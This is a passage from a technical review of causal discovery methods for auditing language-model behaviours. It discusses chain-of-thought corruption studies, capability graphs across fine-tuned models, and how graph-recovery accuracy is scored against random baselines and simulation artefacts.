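The choice of edits matters too. The two studies share four models and six tasks, and they assign different types to 7 of the 24 model-task combinations. For example, GPT-4 on GSM8K is classified as a causal chain in the first study and as isolation in the second, though its accuracy without edits is 94.6% in both. The second study no longer supplies correct solutions or rephrases the instruction, which may explain the difference.

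Both studies depend most on the assumption that a model's response to corrupted reasoning shows how it uses its own reasoning. Bao and colleagues tried several ways to corrupt logical reasoning. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had no significant effect, and when they swapped names or reordered steps, the model usually started a new line of reasoning. They chose to negate the last third because that changed the answers. An arrow from reasoning to answer on these tasks therefore means only that the final statements matter.

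A missing arrow is just as hard to interpret. Random digits cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K to 1.8%, but GPT-4's only to 93.2%. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as a sign that the model has memorised its answers, but a model that reasoned well enough to notice and correct the wrong digits would give the same result.

An auditor could avoid unnatural text by resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off before a chosen step, letting the model write that step many times and comparing the answers that follow. However, resampling cannot test a step that the model never varies.

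The nodes of a graph can also be individual reasoning steps. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) assumes that the steps affect one another as the problem's solution requires, and then measures how causal the model's reasoning is. It therefore takes the graph's structure as given, whereas the edits above are meant to discover it.

Of the three kinds of published graph, these are the closest to a graph among behaviours, because the reasoning and the answer are both outputs. But they represent the whole reasoning text as one variable and the answer only as correct or incorrect.

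### Capabilities across fine-tuned models

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,500 models with one another, using their public leaderboard scores on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks matter most for the result: BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions; and the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

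Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, such as Llama-3-8B. The base model is a common cause of the scores, because a stronger one tends to raise them all. Pooling models fine-tuned from different base models can make unrelated abilities look connected, just as pooling casual and technical prompts did for warmth and agreement in an earlier example. Jin and colleagues therefore analyse the models from each base separately.

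Within such a group, they treat fine-tuning as an intervention that shifts one or more underlying abilities. Nobody assigned the fine-tuning at random, and nobody recorded which abilities it targeted. The nodes are three abilities, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each a weighted sum of the six benchmark scores. They follow the equations

z₁ = noise

z₂ = az₁ + noise

z₃ = bz₁ + cz₂ + noise

The weights that turn scores into abilities are the same for every base model, while a, b, c and the amount of noise can differ.

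### How the method finds the abilities and their order

The method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, needs several base models because it looks for what they have in common:

1. For each base model, it applies independent component analysis, a technique that finds statistically independent sources behind a set of correlated measurements. Like LiNGAM, this works only if the noise is not normally distributed. It gives three sources as weighted sums of benchmark scores, but not their order.
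2. If the order is right, the first source is z₁ apart from its scale, so its weights on the benchmarks must be proportional across all base models. The second source is a mixture of z₁ and z₂. Once the method removes the part that lies along z₁, the rest must also match across base models. The same applies to the third source after the first two.
3. The method tries every order for every base model and keeps the combination that fits best. With three sources and four base models, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

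To measure the fit, Jin and colleagues calculate how far the noise terms in the recovered equations differ from the independent sources found in step 1, with 0 being a perfect match. The worst value for the four base models in the main result was about 0.04.

The first ability draws mostly on BBH and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem-solving. They interpret the second as instruction-following, because it is closest to IFEval, and the third as mathematical reasoning, because it is almost identical to the MATH score. This gives an order from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematical reasoning.

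### What the theorem leaves open

The method's guarantee assumes that every earlier ability affects every later one, so the method looks for the best order and does not test whether each arrow exists. Jin and colleagues recognise this limitation and note that two abilities could be correlated without either causing the other.

Even with perfect data, the theorem fixes each ability only up to a mixture with earlier ones. The second recovered ability might be z₂ or z₂ minus any multiple of z₁, and the choice changes the arrows. The reported effects of z₁ on z₂ are 2.76 for Llama-3-8B, 1.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.00 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.70 for Qwen2.5-14B. If we replace z₂ with z₂ − 1.7z₁, the effects become 1.06, −0.18, 0.30 and 0, and the model fits the scores equally well. Only the differences in this effect between base models stay the same.

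Jin and colleagues choose the mixtures that make each ability resemble a single benchmark as closely as possible. This makes the abilities easier to name, but the data do not determine this choice.

The chosen second ability combines instruction-following with mathematics. It weights IFEval at 0.93 and MATH at 0.77, with small negative weights on the other four benchmarks. The third ability is essentially the MATH score, so the arrow from the second to the third partly connects that score to itself. Even if IFEval and MATH were uncorrelated and had equal variance, 0.93 × IFEval + 0.77 × MATH would correlate with MATH at 0.64. The two abilities are therefore hard to treat as distinct variables.

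### The choice of base models

Jin and colleagues started with the eight most common base models on the leaderboard and kept the five whose scores varied along nearly the same three dimensions. They then ran the method on different subsets of the five and dropped Qwen2-7B, because the remaining four gave the best fit. Selecting base models by fit makes the final fit look better than it would on base models chosen in advance. They state that their causal conclusions apply only to these four.

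Jin and colleagues also tested how the result changes when they add two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 65 and 94 fine-tuned versions respectively. The second and third abilities stayed much the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The ambiguity left by the theorem can't explain this, because it allows only the scale of the first ability to change. They suggest that the samples are too small, or that the effects differ too little between base models for the method to identify the first ability reliably.

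The order differs on other benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks and base models, truthfulness comes first, then general reasoning, then mathematics. In an analysis of three mathematics tests, college mathematics comes before elementary and high-school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. An ability that appears early in such a graph may therefore not be more basic than the later ones.

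### Independent fine-tuning and a direct test

The capability graph depends most on the assumption that, once the base model is fixed, nothing else affects several abilities at once. This assumption could easily fail. If developers who train on more instruction data also tend to add more mathematics problems, instruction following and mathematical ability will rise together without either affecting the other. Some models on the leaderboard also descend from other fine-tuned models and inherit the effects of that earlier training. The method allows the noise terms to be slightly dependent, but it still selects the solution in which they are closest to independent.

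Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics. They fine-tuned base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the change on all six benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the rise in MATH that the graph implies, which we calculate by multiplying the change in the second ability by its reported effect on the third (0.27, 0.59 and 0.54). For Llama-3-8B, the second ability rises by 0.93 × 38 ≈ 35, so the implied rise in MATH is 35 × 0.27 ≈ 10.

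| Base model | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | Rise in MATH implied by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | About 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | About 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | About 11 points |

Jin and colleagues see these results and the higher MATH scores of instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard as support for the arrow. The two Qwen models improved at mathematics by less than half of what the graph implies, and Llama-3-8B did not improve at all. The leaderboard models are weaker evidence, because their developers may have trained them on mathematics as well.

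The experiment does not refute the arrow either. The fine-tuning used IFEval's own prompts, so the models may have learned to do well on that benchmark without becoming much better at following instructions in general. If so, we would expect little effect on mathematics even if the arrow is real.

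## How accuracy on graph recovery is scored

Nobody knows the true graph behind any of these published results, so researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated systems, whose true graph they choose, and score how closely the recovered graph matches it. A score can look respectable even when a random graph, or a graph with no arrows, would score at least as well.

### The standard scores

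Most scores start from three counts: true positives (TP), the arrows in both the recovered graph and the true graph; false positives (FP), the arrows only in the recovered graph; and false negatives (FN), the arrows only in the true graph.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Edge accuracy | The share of ordered pairs of variables that the graph correctly marks as having an arrow or not |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), the share of recovered arrows that are true |
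| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), the share of true arrows that the graph recovers |
| Directed F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Skeleton F1 | The same formula for connections, ignoring their directions |
| Structural Hamming distance (SHD) | The number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph |
| Structural intervention distance (SID) | The number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which the graph can give a wrong answer about how setting X changes Y |

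A reversed arrow is both a false positive and a false negative, but it usually adds only one to the SHD.

Suppose ten behaviours have 12 true arrows among their 90 ordered pairs. A graph with no arrows is correct on the other 78 pairs, so its edge accuracy is 86.7%. Twelve arrows drawn at random, with no two joining the same pair of behaviours, include 12 × 12/90 = 1.6 true arrows on average. The table compares several possible results.

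| Recovered graph | Edge accuracy | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 | Skeleton F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 86.7% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 12 random arrows (average) | 76.9% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 8 true arrows and 13 false ones, none a reversal | 81.1% | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 17 |
| All 12 connections, 6 of them reversed | 86.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 |

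Edge accuracy is nearly useless here because most pairs of behaviours have no arrow between them. A graph with every connection and half the directions correct gets the same score as a graph with no arrows.

A graph can score better than the empty graph on F1 but worse on SHD. The graph with 21 arrows contains two-thirds of the true ones and has an F1 of 0.48, yet its SHD is 17, compared with 12 for the empty graph. Adding an arrow between two behaviours that the recovered graph leaves unconnected lowers the SHD by one if the arrow is true, leaves it unchanged if the true arrow points the other way, and raises it by one if there is no true connection. The expected SHD therefore falls only if the arrow is more likely to be true than to join two behaviours with no true connection. The expected F1 rises whenever the arrow's chance of being true is more than half the current F1, or about 24%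 for this graph. F1 therefore tends to favour methods that guess freely, while SHD tends to favour cautious ones.

### Wrong arrows and wrong predictions

SHD counts every mistake equally, although some matter much more to an auditor who wants to predict the effect of a change. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proposed SID for this reason in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. Their method predicts how setting X changes Y by holding fixed the direct causes of X in the recovered graph and measuring how Y varies with X in the recorded data. If Y is one of those causes, the method predicts no change in Y. SID counts the ordered pairs (X, Y) for which this prediction can be wrong even with unlimited data.

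For the running example, where the true graph is W → A → H, there are six ordered pairs:

| Recovered graph | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| W → A → H with an extra arrow W → H | 1 | 0 |
| W ← A → H | 1 | 3 |
| No arrows | 2 | 3 |
| W ← A ← H | 2 | 6 |

The extra arrow does not make the predictions wrong, because with enough data its estimated strength comes out as zero. Reversing the arrow between warmth and agreement gives wrong predictions for the effect of warmth on each of the other two behaviours and for the effect of agreement on warmth.

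The empty graph's score is misleading. SID uses a graph only to decide which variables to hold fixed. An analyst using the empty graph holds nothing fixed and still finds the correct effect of warmth on hedging, −0.4, even though the graph implies there is no effect.

With ten behaviours, a single reversed arrow can make up to 18 of the 90 predictions wrong. If only 12 arrows are true, a graph that connects every pair in the correct causal order has 33 false arrows out of 45, yet its SID is 0. SID is therefore a poor guide to which effects are direct. It is also of little use for judging how a graph will perform on small samples, where extra arrows make the estimates noisier.

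### When the data fix only an equivalence class

Conditional independence leaves three graphs for the running example: W → A → H, W ← A → H and W ← A ← H. The first is the true graph, the second has one of the two directions right, and the third has neither. A method that picks one of the three at random therefore gets half the directions right on average, but it picks the true graph only a third of the time. Its chance of picking the true graph in all of ten such systems is 1 in 59,049.

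A perfect directed score from observational data therefore needs an explanation. The method may rely on an extra assumption that the simulation satisfies, such as noise that is not normally distributed. The test may also reveal the answer, for example by listing the variables in causal order.

One remedy is to score only what the data can determine, by comparing the output with the CPDAG, the single graph that represents the whole class. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) defines precision and recall between an estimated and a true CPDAG. Another remedy is to report the full range of possible scores. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which tests algorithms on real physical systems, calculates precision and recall for every graph in the class that a method returns. Peters and Bühlmann give lower and upper bounds on SID, which are 0 and 6 for the running example.

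These choices can change the score. The output W – A – H has an SHD of 0 from the true CPDAG but 2 from the true graph, so a reported SHD is hard to interpret unless the author specifies the comparison.

### What an undirected line costs

Benchmarks differ in how they score an undirected line where the true graph has an arrow. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) count the line as one SHD error, the same as a reversal, and give it no credit in directed F1. In *OCDB*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat the line as two arrows, one in each direction, and count every arrow that differs from the true graph. A line then counts as one error where the true graph has an arrow and two where it has no connection, while a reversal counts as two. They argue that a reversal is worse than a line because it leads to an explanation opposite to the facts.

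Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, let the evaluator choose the penalty. Their method can answer "uncertain" about any possible arrow, and they adjust the scores to

precision = TP / (TP + FP + αU₀)

recall = TP / (TP + FN + βU₁),

where U₀ is the number of uncertain answers about arrows that do not exist, U₁ is the number about arrows that do, and α and β lie between 0 and 1.

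Suppose a method finds all 12 connections among the ten behaviours, directs eight correctly and leaves four undirected. If it guessed the four directions at random, it would get two right on average. The adjusted F1 in the table counts an undirected connection as an uncertain answer in both directions.

| Score | Four lines left undirected | Four coin tosses (average) |
|---|---|---|
| SHD, Deb and colleagues' rule | 4 | 2 |
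| Distance, Zhou and colleagues' rule | 4 | 4 |
| Directed F1, Deb and colleagues' rule | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted F1, α = β = 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted F1, α = β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted F1, α = β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Under Deb and colleagues' rules, the method scores better by guessing at random than by reporting an answer as unknown. Zhou and colleagues' rule favours neither. Adjusted F1 can favour either, depending on the penalties.

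Patel and colleagues gave language models descriptions of eight medical variables and asked which caused which. Raising the penalty for answering "uncertain" from zero to its full value lowered the adjusted F1 by about 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b. They take this as a sign that models often appear more capable than they are. But the adjusted score can never rise as the penalty increases, and the size of the drop reflects how often a model answered "uncertain", which a careful model may do often.

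### Two benchmarks for language-model agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of score. Both test how well language models discover causal graphs of invented systems, rather than graphs of a model's own behaviour, so they are relevant here only for what they show about scoring.

Deb and colleagues' Active Causal Discovery Benchmark has 48 systems with four to seven variables each. An agent sees 15 to 50 records and can then make a limited number of interventions, each setting one variable, before it submits a graph. The comparison method runs PC and then intervenes on whichever variable has the most undirected lines. The random method picks a number of arrows, from zero to the maximum, and places them without looking at the data. The benchmark has no empty-graph baseline, but the number of true arrows in each system determines the SHD of an empty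 graph.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with interventions | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 with interventions | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| PC without interventions | 82.6% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 6.25 |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |
| Empty graph | – | 0 | 0 | 6.83 |

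GPT-5.4's F1 of 22.9% is unimpressive compared with that of the random graphs. Claude beats the random graphs on both F1 and SHD, but its SHD is slightly worse than an empty graph's. PC without interventions has a lower F1 than the random graphs because it leaves most edges undirected, though the few arrows it draws are usually right.

The random graphs score so well because the true graphs are dense, with 58% of the possible connections present on average. The random method places half of the possible connections on average and gets half the directions right. If a share ρ of the possible connections exists, its precision is therefore about ρ/2 and its recall about 1/4. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is then about ρ/(1 + 2ρ), which Deb and colleagues found to fit their measurements approximately. With sparser graphs, the random F1 fell to 16.9%. Deb and colleagues present their results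 as an audit of the benchmark and plan to recalibrate its density.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's predictions separately from its graph. In each task, the agent studies measurements of a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, then predicts the resonance frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tasks when it was given only recorded measurements, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.471. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy was 80% and its F1 was 0.80.

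The two scores can diverge because predicting one variable doesn't require knowing the whole graph. In the running example, the equation H = −0.5A + noise predicts hedging from agreement equally well whether warmth causes agreement or agreement causes warmth. The prediction test that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used for their concept graphs has the same limitation.

Accuracy can also fall while the graphs stay about as good, as happened when Yang and colleagues replaced linear equations with quadratic ones in four-variable systems. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. It had found plausible causes but not the equation that linked them to the frequency.

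### Comparison with random guesses

Petersen (2024) argues in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* that every evaluation should include random guesses as a negative control. Comparing a new algorithm only with older ones cannot show that any of them works.

For connections without directions, exact formulas give the precision and recall expected from random guessing. If the true graph has t of the m possible connections and a guess places g at random, the number of correct connections follows a hypergeometric distribution, so the expected precision is t/m and the expected recall is g/m. Guessing more connections therefore raises expected recall without lowering expected precision. In Petersen's example, where the true graph has five variables and eight of the ten possible connections, random guesses of seven connections had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75.

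The same distribution gives a significance test. In the ten-behaviour example, the graph with 8 true arrows and 13 false ones places 21 of the 45 possible connections. A random guess with 21 connections would include at least 8 of the 12 true ones about 10% of the time, so the connections alone are weak evidence. But all eight also point the right way, and a random guess that chose each direction by coin toss would get eight or more arrows right only about once in 1,000 tries. The graph almost certainly reflects some real information, even though its SHD is worse than the empty graph's.

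Arrow directions in an acyclic graph are not independent, because some combinations would create a cycle. For scores that depend on direction, Petersen therefore uses simulated random graphs as a control, with as many arrows as the algorithm tends to produce. If the algorithm returns an equivalence class, the control does too.

Petersen compared PC with random guessing on simulated systems of ten variables and 400 records. With 15 true connections, PC's average SHD was 10.1, compared with 21.3 for guessing (p = 0.002). With 30, it was 27.3, compared with 31.2, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). PC's skeleton precision in the systems with 30 connections was 0.85, which is less impressive given that guessing achieved 0.66.

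Controls can also change the ranking of algorithms. Petersen ran five algorithms on a well-known dataset of protein measurements with 11 variables and 20 accepted arrows. NOTEARS, which searches for a graph by continuous optimisation, had the lowest SHD at 22, and PC had 23. But PC placed 24 connections and NOTEARS only 16, and random graphs with more connections tend to have a higher SHD. After allowing for this, PC was further from chance (p = 0.001, against 0.05 for NOTEARS). An empty graph would have an SHD of 20, lower than any of the five algorithms scored.

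Researchers have begun to compare recovered graphs with random ones. For each result, *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) draws a random graph with the same number of arrows and reports how often the random graph's structural Hamming distance (SHD) is at least as good as the recovered graph's. The paper's algorithm did substantially better than the random graphs.

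The same check helps with results that lack a control. In Mazaheri and colleagues' simulations with ten variables and about 25 arrows, the methods based on independence tests had an SHD of 15 to 19 when effects were weak. An empty graph would have an SHD of about 25, and random graphs with 25 arrows would average about 29, so these methods had recovered part of the true graph.

### Variance that gives away the causal order

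A method can beat random guessing by exploiting a quirk of the simulation. For example, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to grow along the causal order in data simulated the usual way, because each variable gets variation from its causes and adds its own noise.

Many benchmarks draw coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. If both coefficients in a chain of three variables are 1.25 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2.6 and 5.0, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

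Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with varsortability, the share of cause–effect pairs, direct or indirect, in which the effect has the larger variance. If paths of different lengths join a pair, the pair counts once for each length. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the whole causal order, and chance would give 0.5. In the running example, the variances of W, A and H are 1, 1.64 and 1.41. The effect has the larger variance for W and A and for W and H, but not for A and H, so varsortability is 2/3. In Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, it averaged more than 0.94.

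To show how much this matters, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it, setting small coefficients to zero. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two of the leading optimisation methods at the time. When the researchers rescaled every variable to have variance 1, all three methods did far worse, except for one version of GOLEM, which improved.

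NOTEARS is sensitive to scale because it looks for the graph with the smallest total squared prediction error. For warmth and agreement in the running example, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 for W → A and 1.64 + 0.61 = 2.25 for A → W, so NOTEARS picks the correct direction. If the auditor doubles every warmth score, the totals become 5 and 4.08, and NOTEARS picks the wrong direction. Methods that rely on correlations, such as PC with partial correlations, give the same answer for the original and doubled scores.

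An auditor's scales for warmth and hedging are arbitrary, so if a method succeeds in simulations by sorting variables by their variance, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on behaviour scores. On the protein data, varsortability was only 0.57, and the optimisation methods no longer had a consistent advantage.

The leak may also affect the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, which draws coefficients from the same range and gives every variable in a system the same noise variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved a directed F1 of 36.1% on this benchmark from observational data alone, higher than with interventions. Deb and colleagues shuffled the variables' labels so that the names could not reveal the order, but they did not test a method that sorts by variance, which would show how much of the 36.1% the variances could explain.

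### Standardising and its limits

Many later benchmarks try to fix this by standardising the data, rescaling each variable to have mean 0 and variance 1. Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged, and these can also reveal the causal order. In the chain with coefficients of 1.25, the first two variables correlate at 0.78 and the last two at 0.89, because noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing that the arrows point in the direction in which correlations grow beats chance on such chains, even though the forward and reversed chains belong to the same equivalence class.

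The rule works only when the simulation has this pattern. In the running example, the correlation between warmth and agreement is 0.62, and the correlation between agreement and hedging is 0.54 in absolute value, so the rule would pick W ← A ← H, with both arrows reversed.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, describe a more general version of the leak. A variable's R² is the share of its variance that all the other variables together can explain. In common simulations, R² tends to increase along the causal order, and rescaling the variables does not change R². Sorting the variables by R² can therefore match or beat established algorithms. It is not yet known how often real data show this pattern, so a high score on such simulations may not carry over to real data.

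*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardising each variable as the simulation generates it, before it influences the next one. In the chain with coefficients of 1.25, this makes both correlations 0.78, so they no longer reveal the order of the variables. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) objects that the method limits the simulated systems, because the ratio of a coefficient to the noise always lies between 0.5 and 2. Its own generator also allows effects much weaker or stronger than the noise.

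Testing on systems from a single generator is not enough to judge a method. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 1,200 simulated systems, some with random equations and others based on real-world processes or scientific formulas, and the rankings changed substantially from one family to another. They also point out that some recent discovery methods are neural networks trained on large collections of simulated systems, so their scores may be inflated by similarity between the training and test systems. Once a benchmark is public, its systems can become training data, so Li and colleagues are holding back half of theirs for later rounds of testing.

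## Checking a graph when the true one is unknown

A method's score on simulated graphs measures its performance on the systems someone chose to simulate. A deployed model may differ from those systems, and an auditor cannot check by how much because nobody knows the model's true graph.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, show that the choice of simulated graphs can change which algorithm performs better. They compared two algorithms on linear systems with 50 variables. DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, can in principle recover every direction when its assumptions hold, as they did here, whereas FLOP can recover only an equivalence class. On random graphs, FLOP made fewer errors because their small equivalence classes left few directions undecided. On chains without colliders, FLOP found the connections but had to guess the directions,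 and DirectLiNGAM did better. An auditor who does not know the shape of the behaviour graph cannot tell which result applies.

Methods can also lose their advantage on real data. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Experts judged which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the companies' accounts. The team measured how often a method ranked a direct effect above one that was not direct, where guessing gives 50%. When they compared effects of the same action, the best discovery method scored 70%, even though they had tuned it on the experts' answers, while a simple correlation between actions and later changes scored 82%. Correlation led partly because some items respond to many actions, but it still led by 64% to 58% when the team compared effects on the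 same item. The experts may have made mistakes, so these scores do not prove that the methods failed.

Some evidence, however, suggests that tests on generated data can predict results on real data. *iTAG* (2026) describes a system that generates text to match a chosen causal graph, for testing algorithms that extract such graphs from text. It reports that the relative performance of three algorithms on the generated text closely matched that on real text (correlations of at least 0.92). But confirming this required real texts with known graphs, and no equivalent exists for a model's behaviours.

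### Predicting interventions held back from the analysis

An auditor can set some experiments aside, predict their results from the graph, and then run them. In the running example, W → A → H predicts that raising warmth by one unit lowers hedging by 0.4. The two equivalent graphs predict no change, so a drop in hedging would refute both.

A correct prediction supports only the parts of the graph it depends on. An auditor who drew arrows from warmth to both agreement and hedging, but none between those two, could also predict the drop of 0.4. Setting warmth and agreement at the same time distinguishes the two graphs, because hedging then follows warmth in this graph and agreement in the other.

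The held-out experiment should also use a different kind of manipulation from those used to recover the graph. If instructions to be warmer raise agreement directly, as in the earlier example, an auditor who wrongly draws W → A may still correctly predict the effect of another such instruction. Fixing a warm opening that expresses no agreement is a better test, because it may not affect agreement directly.

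### Right predictions, wrong cause

An investigator can accurately predict the effects of new combinations of interventions and still be wrong about the cause. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic organisms, which are simulated networks of 20 genes that control three measurable traits. In some of them, one gene or external signal is stuck in an abnormal state. An investigator can run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking or boosting a gene, and then predicts the effect of altering two genes at once and names the fault.

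One investigator was a program that knew the form of the equations and tested every gene. On healthy organisms of medium difficulty, 98% of its predictions were close enough to count as correct. The table gives its results on organisms with a fault.

| Difficulty | Prediction accuracy | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 0% |
| Medium | 93% | 10% |
| Hard | 69% | 55% |

Random diagnosis scored 3% on easy organisms and 8% on medium ones, so the program did no better than chance there. Prediction at these two levels is also easier than it seems. Because an intervention usually moves only one of the three traits, predicting the same middle value every time was right about two-thirds of the time on healthy organisms at these levels, compared with only 35% on hard ones. Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed software problems that affected some results, so the exact figures may change.

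A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct either. Claude Opus 4.6 restored normal traits in all 20 medium organisms but identified the fault in only 55% of them. In one easy organism, it diagnosed a gene as stuck on and blocked it. Every trait returned to normal, but the real fault was a different gene that was stuck off. Similarly, a developer might reduce a model's agreement by making the model less warm, even if warmth hadn't contributed to the rise in agreement.

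In a companion paper, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), the same team simulated every possible fault and experiment for 60 organisms. The permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of them. In the other seven, at least one other fault would have given the same results in every experiment.

Language models ran at least one experiment that could rule out a rival explanation in 91% of the relevant sessions, but reached the correct diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. When the researchers showed the models a full record of experiments and what each of two candidate faults predicted, the models chose correctly 88–100% of the time. Without those predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%. An auditor can likewise write down what each rival graph predicts before running an experiment.

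Correct diagnoses were also much more common when a model had pushed the faulty component both up and down (71%) than in one direction only (4%). This may be partly because models tested a component more thoroughly once they suspected it. But testing in only one direction can also miss arrows. Suppose a model hedges if its reply is either formal or technical, and a certain prompt makes it both. Removing either behaviour alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to cause hedging, so an auditor who only suppresses behaviours one at a time would miss both arrows. Adding either behaviour to a reply with neither would reveal its arrow.

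### Searching for a rival that fits the same data

Before trusting a graph, an auditor can look for another graph that fits every result so far. Suppose a model never disagrees warmly in the recorded replies. Then the rules "it hedges when it disagrees" and "it hedges when it disagrees coldly" fit the data equally well, but only the second requires an arrow from warmth to hedging. The auditor can decide between them by making the model disagree warmly and checking whether it still hedges.

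*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures how often this kind of ambiguity matters. Each puzzle in the benchmark gives the results of several interventions on a system of yes-or-no variables. The solver has to write rules that reproduce those results, and the benchmark then tests the rules on new interventions. On 250 puzzles that revealed the causal order, a search program found rules that fitted all the training data 98% of the time, but only 61% of those rule sets also predicted every held-out result.

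Batzoglou then reduced the ambiguity in 100 of the systems. Language models and automated searches proposed rival rules, and each rival that fitted the training data led to a new experiment that ruled it out. This continued until none of the rivals found still fitted the data. Batzoglou does not claim that the surviving rules are unique, because the searches could have missed a rival.

The study also shows that a model can have a high average score even when most of its graphs contain errors. When the puzzles did not reveal the causal order, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.89 on the arrows, but it found exactly the right causes for every variable in only 28% of puzzles.

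### Stability under resampling and rewording

An arrow may have been due to chance if it disappears when the auditor draws new replies, and it may depend on particular wording if it disappears when the auditor rewrites the instructions or the grading questions.

The auditor should resample whole prompts rather than individual replies, because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. Jonnalagedda and colleagues faced a similar problem with repeated records from the same companies. Their 89,931 records carried as much information as 58,452 independent ones for one account item, but only as much as 3,645 for another.

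Real arrows can also fail this check. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting an arrow, the arrow will appear in all ten independent runs only about 11% of the time. Conversely, a false arrow caused by a biased grader can appear in every run.

### Graphs learned on overlapping sets of behaviours

Another check is to run the same algorithm on different subsets of the behaviours and see whether the resulting graphs contradict each other. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Compatibility* that the graphs will not contradict each other if every subset meets the algorithm's assumptions and the data are unlimited.

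The earlier cancellation example can produce a contradiction. Warmth (W) raises hedging (H) directly and lowers it by the same amount through agreement (A). We add the technicality of the reply (T), which raises hedging and is independent of warmth and agreement. PC returns W → A ← H when run on warmth, agreement and hedging, but A → H ← T when run on agreement, hedging and technicality. The two graphs disagree about whether hedging causes agreement or agreement causes hedging, so at least one must be wrong.

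The contradiction does not show which graph is wrong or why. In this example, the cancelling effects violate faithfulness, and the subset without warmth also omits a common cause of agreement and hedging.

Agreement affects hedging in this system, but FCI would get this wrong and still pass the check. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so its output from both subsets would be that neither causes the other and that something unmeasured affects both.

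Faller and colleagues also turned the number of contradictions into a score and tested it on 100 simulated datasets. The score was informative but far from reliable. It correlated with structural Hamming distance (SHD) at 0.52 after they adjusted for the density of the true graph. When they used it to choose between two settings of an algorithm, they got the more accurate graph in 68% of cases and the less accurate one in 28%.

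An algorithm can also avoid contradictions by producing graphs that imply very little. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by entropy, draws an arrow from each to all later ones, and allows for a hidden common cause between every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, but they don't give the size of any effect.

Faller and colleagues do not say how many contradictions are too many. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, address this with a prediction test. They learn one graph without variable X and another without Y, then use the two graphs to predict how X and Y are related. If the predictions are no better than those made without causal information, they reject the algorithm's output.

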